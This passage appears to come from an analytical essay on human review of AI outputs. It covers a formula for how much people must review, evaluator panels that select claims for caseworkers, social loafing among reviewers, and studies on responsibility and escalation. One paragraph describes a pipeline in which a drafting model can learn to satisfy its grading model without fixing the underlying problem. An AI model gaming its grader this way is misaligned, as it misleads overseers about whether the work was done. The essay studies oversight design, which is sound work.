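share to review = (target accuracy − accuracy before review) / ((1 − accuracy before review) × catch rate)

If a system is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of its errors, people have to review at least 85 per cent of the outputs to reach a target of 80 per cent accuracy. If the required share is above 100 per cent, even reviewing every output will not meet the target, and the organisation needs a better system or better reviewers.

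According to the formula, people would have to review 71 per cent of claims for the benefits office to reach 99 per cent accuracy. The formula assumes that reviewers are no more likely to see wrong outputs than correct ones. The panel reaches about 99.1 per cent with people reviewing only 11 per cent of claims, because it sends them a much larger share of the wrong outputs than of the correct ones. This is the best argument for letting evaluators choose what people read, as long as the law permits it and somebody keeps checking the evaluators' choices.

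Masking grows with the number of stages. In Azevedo's simulations of five linked stages, the ratio of accuracy after correction to accuracy before it rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last. But the simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas, including a fixed catch rate, so they mainly confirm that the mathematics is consistent. Real reviewers tire, and they change their habits when a system improves. Azevedo did not do a field study or compare the method with simpler ways of allocating review.

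Field evidence on human oversight is scarce. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, reports that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms took place under simulated conditions. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), lists basic questions that are still open, such as when to involve a person, whom to involve and how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

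Wahi describes a pipeline in real use that rewrites instructions for contract and software reviews. One AI model diagnoses a failure, another drafts a change and a third grades the draft. Only a separate controller can apply the change, so no single model can push through a bad one. After three failed attempts, the controller restores the last working version. However, Wahi admits that a drafting model that retains earlier objections can learn to satisfy the grader without fixing the problem. Wahi also writes little about human reviewers, because models and ordinary code carry out these stages.

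### Whether more stages weaken responsibility

A serious objection to adding stages is that each reviewer may rely on the others. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people making less effort in a group because they share the responsibility. A caseworker may skim a claim because a panel of three evaluators has already checked it, while the engineers may accept a mediocre panel because a caseworker will look at the result.

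The effect could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose two caseworkers independently read each of the 1,098 flagged claims, and the office corrects any error that either of them finds. If each catches 70 per cent of the errors, together they catch 91 per cent, which is what the office needs to match full review, with about a fifth of the reading. But if each reads less carefully because of the other and catches only 45 per cent, together they catch 70 per cent, the same as one careful caseworker working alone.

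Experiments suggest that task design affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system offered participants six, four, two or one of them, which they could also reject. Participants offered one action decided faster and felt less responsible for a crash, while those offered two felt as responsible as those offered six.

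The drone study supports giving a caseworker real alternatives, such as granting the claim, refusing it or asking for more evidence. An "approve" button with an option to reject may not be enough, since participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. However, only the group with a single action made better decisions than the others. That action was normally the right one, so following the AI was a good strategy. The participants were not experts and no real drone could crash, so professionals might react differently.

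In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent. Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing when the interface made the agent an equal member of the discussion than when it kept the agent to one side. Their more flexible partners reported no difference. This is weak evidence for any particular screen design, but it suggests loafing is not inevitable.

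Across four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a harmful mistake if her partner was an AI than if it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in her place. This addresses the worry that nobody will be blamed, but it does not show that the person will be more careful. The added blame could also make things worse for a caseworker who is held responsible for an error she never saw because a threshold was badly chosen.

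The better reply to the objection is to assign responsibility for each stage separately. *LAAF* describes escalation procedures that specify the trigger, the people in charge and the response time. At the benefits office, each caseworker would be responsible for the claims she decided, and the manager who approved the threshold for the 46 errors that no caseworker saw.
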